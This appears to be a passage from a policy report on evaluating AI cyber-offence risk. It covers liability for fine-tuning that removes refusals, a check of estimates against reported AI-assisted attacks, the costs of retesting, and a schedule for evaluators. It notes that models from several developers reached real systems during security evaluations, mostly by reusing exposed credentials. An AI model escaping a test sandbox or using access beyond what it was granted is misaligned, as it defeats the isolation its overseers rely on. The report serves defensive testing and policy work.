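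A compute threshold is clear but a poor measure of danger. A small fine-tuning run that removes refusals can increase the danger more than a large one that teaches the model Portuguese. SB 1047 dealt with this sensibly by making the original developer responsible for the small changes, which the developer can also test most easily in advance.

In American product liability cases, courts often consider whether the manufacturer could have foreseen a modification, but they differ on how much this matters. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a customer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a molding machine. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for the resulting injury, despite evidence that it knew about the practice. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a case about a meat grinder without its guard, the same court held that a manufacturer could still be liable for failing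 to warn about such a change.

A developer could compare the removal of refusals to the hole in the gate. But a warning does little good when the person modifying the product wants to cause harm, and it is unsettled whether courts will treat a model as a product.

A developer that has tested how malicious fine-tuning changes its model can hardly claim that such retraining was unforeseeable, so the law could discourage testing. But one could also argue that this kind of modification is now so well known that failing to test for it would look careless. Lawmakers could remove the conflict by giving developers some credit in court for tests they ran, published and acted on.

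### Checking estimates against real attacks

Records of real attacks can show whether an estimate was roughly right, but they arrive late. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported that in September 2026 software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, experts still hadn't observed a rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws companies were finding. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). These statements may concern slightly different things, but they suggest that attacks can rise for weeks before anyone can confirm it.

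The NCSC says that attackers used software designed for authorized security testing, together with cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to closed ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. This fits an adversary with little skill who borrows someone else's scaffold and attacks many poorly defended targets. The attacks provide little evidence about hardened targets like Zero Energy, so they neither confirm nor contradict the most alarming test results.

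The report is relevant to a disputed input to the models of expected harm, the number of attempts per attacker. This was never the largest source of added harm in SaferAI's estimates, partly because the experts thought gangs would limit their attempts. The NCSC describes greater speed, scale and persistence at lower cost, which is some evidence that attempts will rise more than those experts expected.

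An assessor can make this check more precise by comparing each factor separately. In the accounting-firm example, 20 gangs each made 50 attempts a year, for a total of 1,000 attempts and 50 successes. The model predicted that AI would raise these totals to 1,440 attempts and about 95 successes. If investigators then counted about 1,440 attempts but only 50 successes, the model would appear to have predicted the number of attempts correctly but overestimated the success rate, perhaps because firms had improved their defenses. If only some victims report attacks, year-to-year changes are more informative than the totals, as long as the share who report stays about the same.

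Counts of vulnerabilities and attacks can also rise for reasons unrelated to capability. Epoch AI found that serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after Mythos Preview became available to selected defenders. But Anthropic's program for those defenders included up to $100 million in credits, so much of the increase may have come from more spending on the search. Attack counts may also rise because criminals buy more computing or because victims get better at recognizing AI-assisted attacks.

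### What repeated testing costs

Rerunning a test is often cheap compared with building it. At the median prices, twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000 in model usage, but the range took AISI five months to build. The strongest models now solve it every time, so their success rates no longer rank them. It is still useful for testing weaker models, and the first solve by an open-weight model would be an important event.

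Expert judgment is slower to update. SaferAI's human study of a single scenario took eight weeks. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it would grow by about 31% in that time.

Testing can also do harm. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Each additional test of a capable agent could let this happen again, so the budget has to include secure isolation and someone to watch the runs.

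Developers should pay for most retesting, because they profit from the models and can test them without safeguards. Governments have reason to pay for the expensive ranges, which many developers can share, and for testing open models whose developers won't test them. Anthropic suggests in its policy that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, and that any outside body requiring such analyses should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. This seems reasonable as long as the analysis covers the category's most capable model with the loosest access.

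Academic groups and small nonprofits can't afford to repeat everything, but they can follow the same model over time, which larger institutions often neglect to do. The schedule below assumes 20 private hacking tasks, including a few that no model has solved, and one written description of an adversary. The evaluator tests one current model and one older open-weight model that never changes.

| When | What to do | Act if |
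|---|---|---|
| At the start | Run both models 5 times on each task with a simple fixed scaffold and with the best public one. Set the alert level. | The current model is above the alert level: tell the developer and a government institute before publishing |
| Every month | Spend an hour checking prices, new scaffolds, access rules and incident reports against the adversary specification | A change would roughly double what the adversary can do or afford: bring the next test forward |
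| Every 3 months | Repeat the first test on both models, using whichever public scaffold is now best | The older model has improved: recalculate the margin for released weights |
| Within 2 weeks of a major event, such as a release of weights or a serious attack | Retest only what the event affects | The estimate has moved past the alert level: withdraw the old figure and publish the new one |
| Every year | Replace tasks that every model solves, revise the adversary, and compare the forecasts with reported attacks | The forecasts missed in the same direction twice: change the method as well as the numbers |

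Each model needs 200 runs per quarter, 100 with each scaffold. AISI paid about $10 on average for runs of up to 50 million tokens. At that price, the runs cost about $2,000 per model per quarter, or $16,000 a year for both models. An evaluator with about $8,000 a year could test the older model every six months with both scaffolds and the current model every three months with only the best one.

With 100 runs, a change of less than about 13 percentage points between two tests could easily be noise. The evaluator should repeat a surprising result before raising an alarm, unless the model has solved a task that no model had solved before. In that case a single success, confirmed by someone who has read the transcript, is enough.
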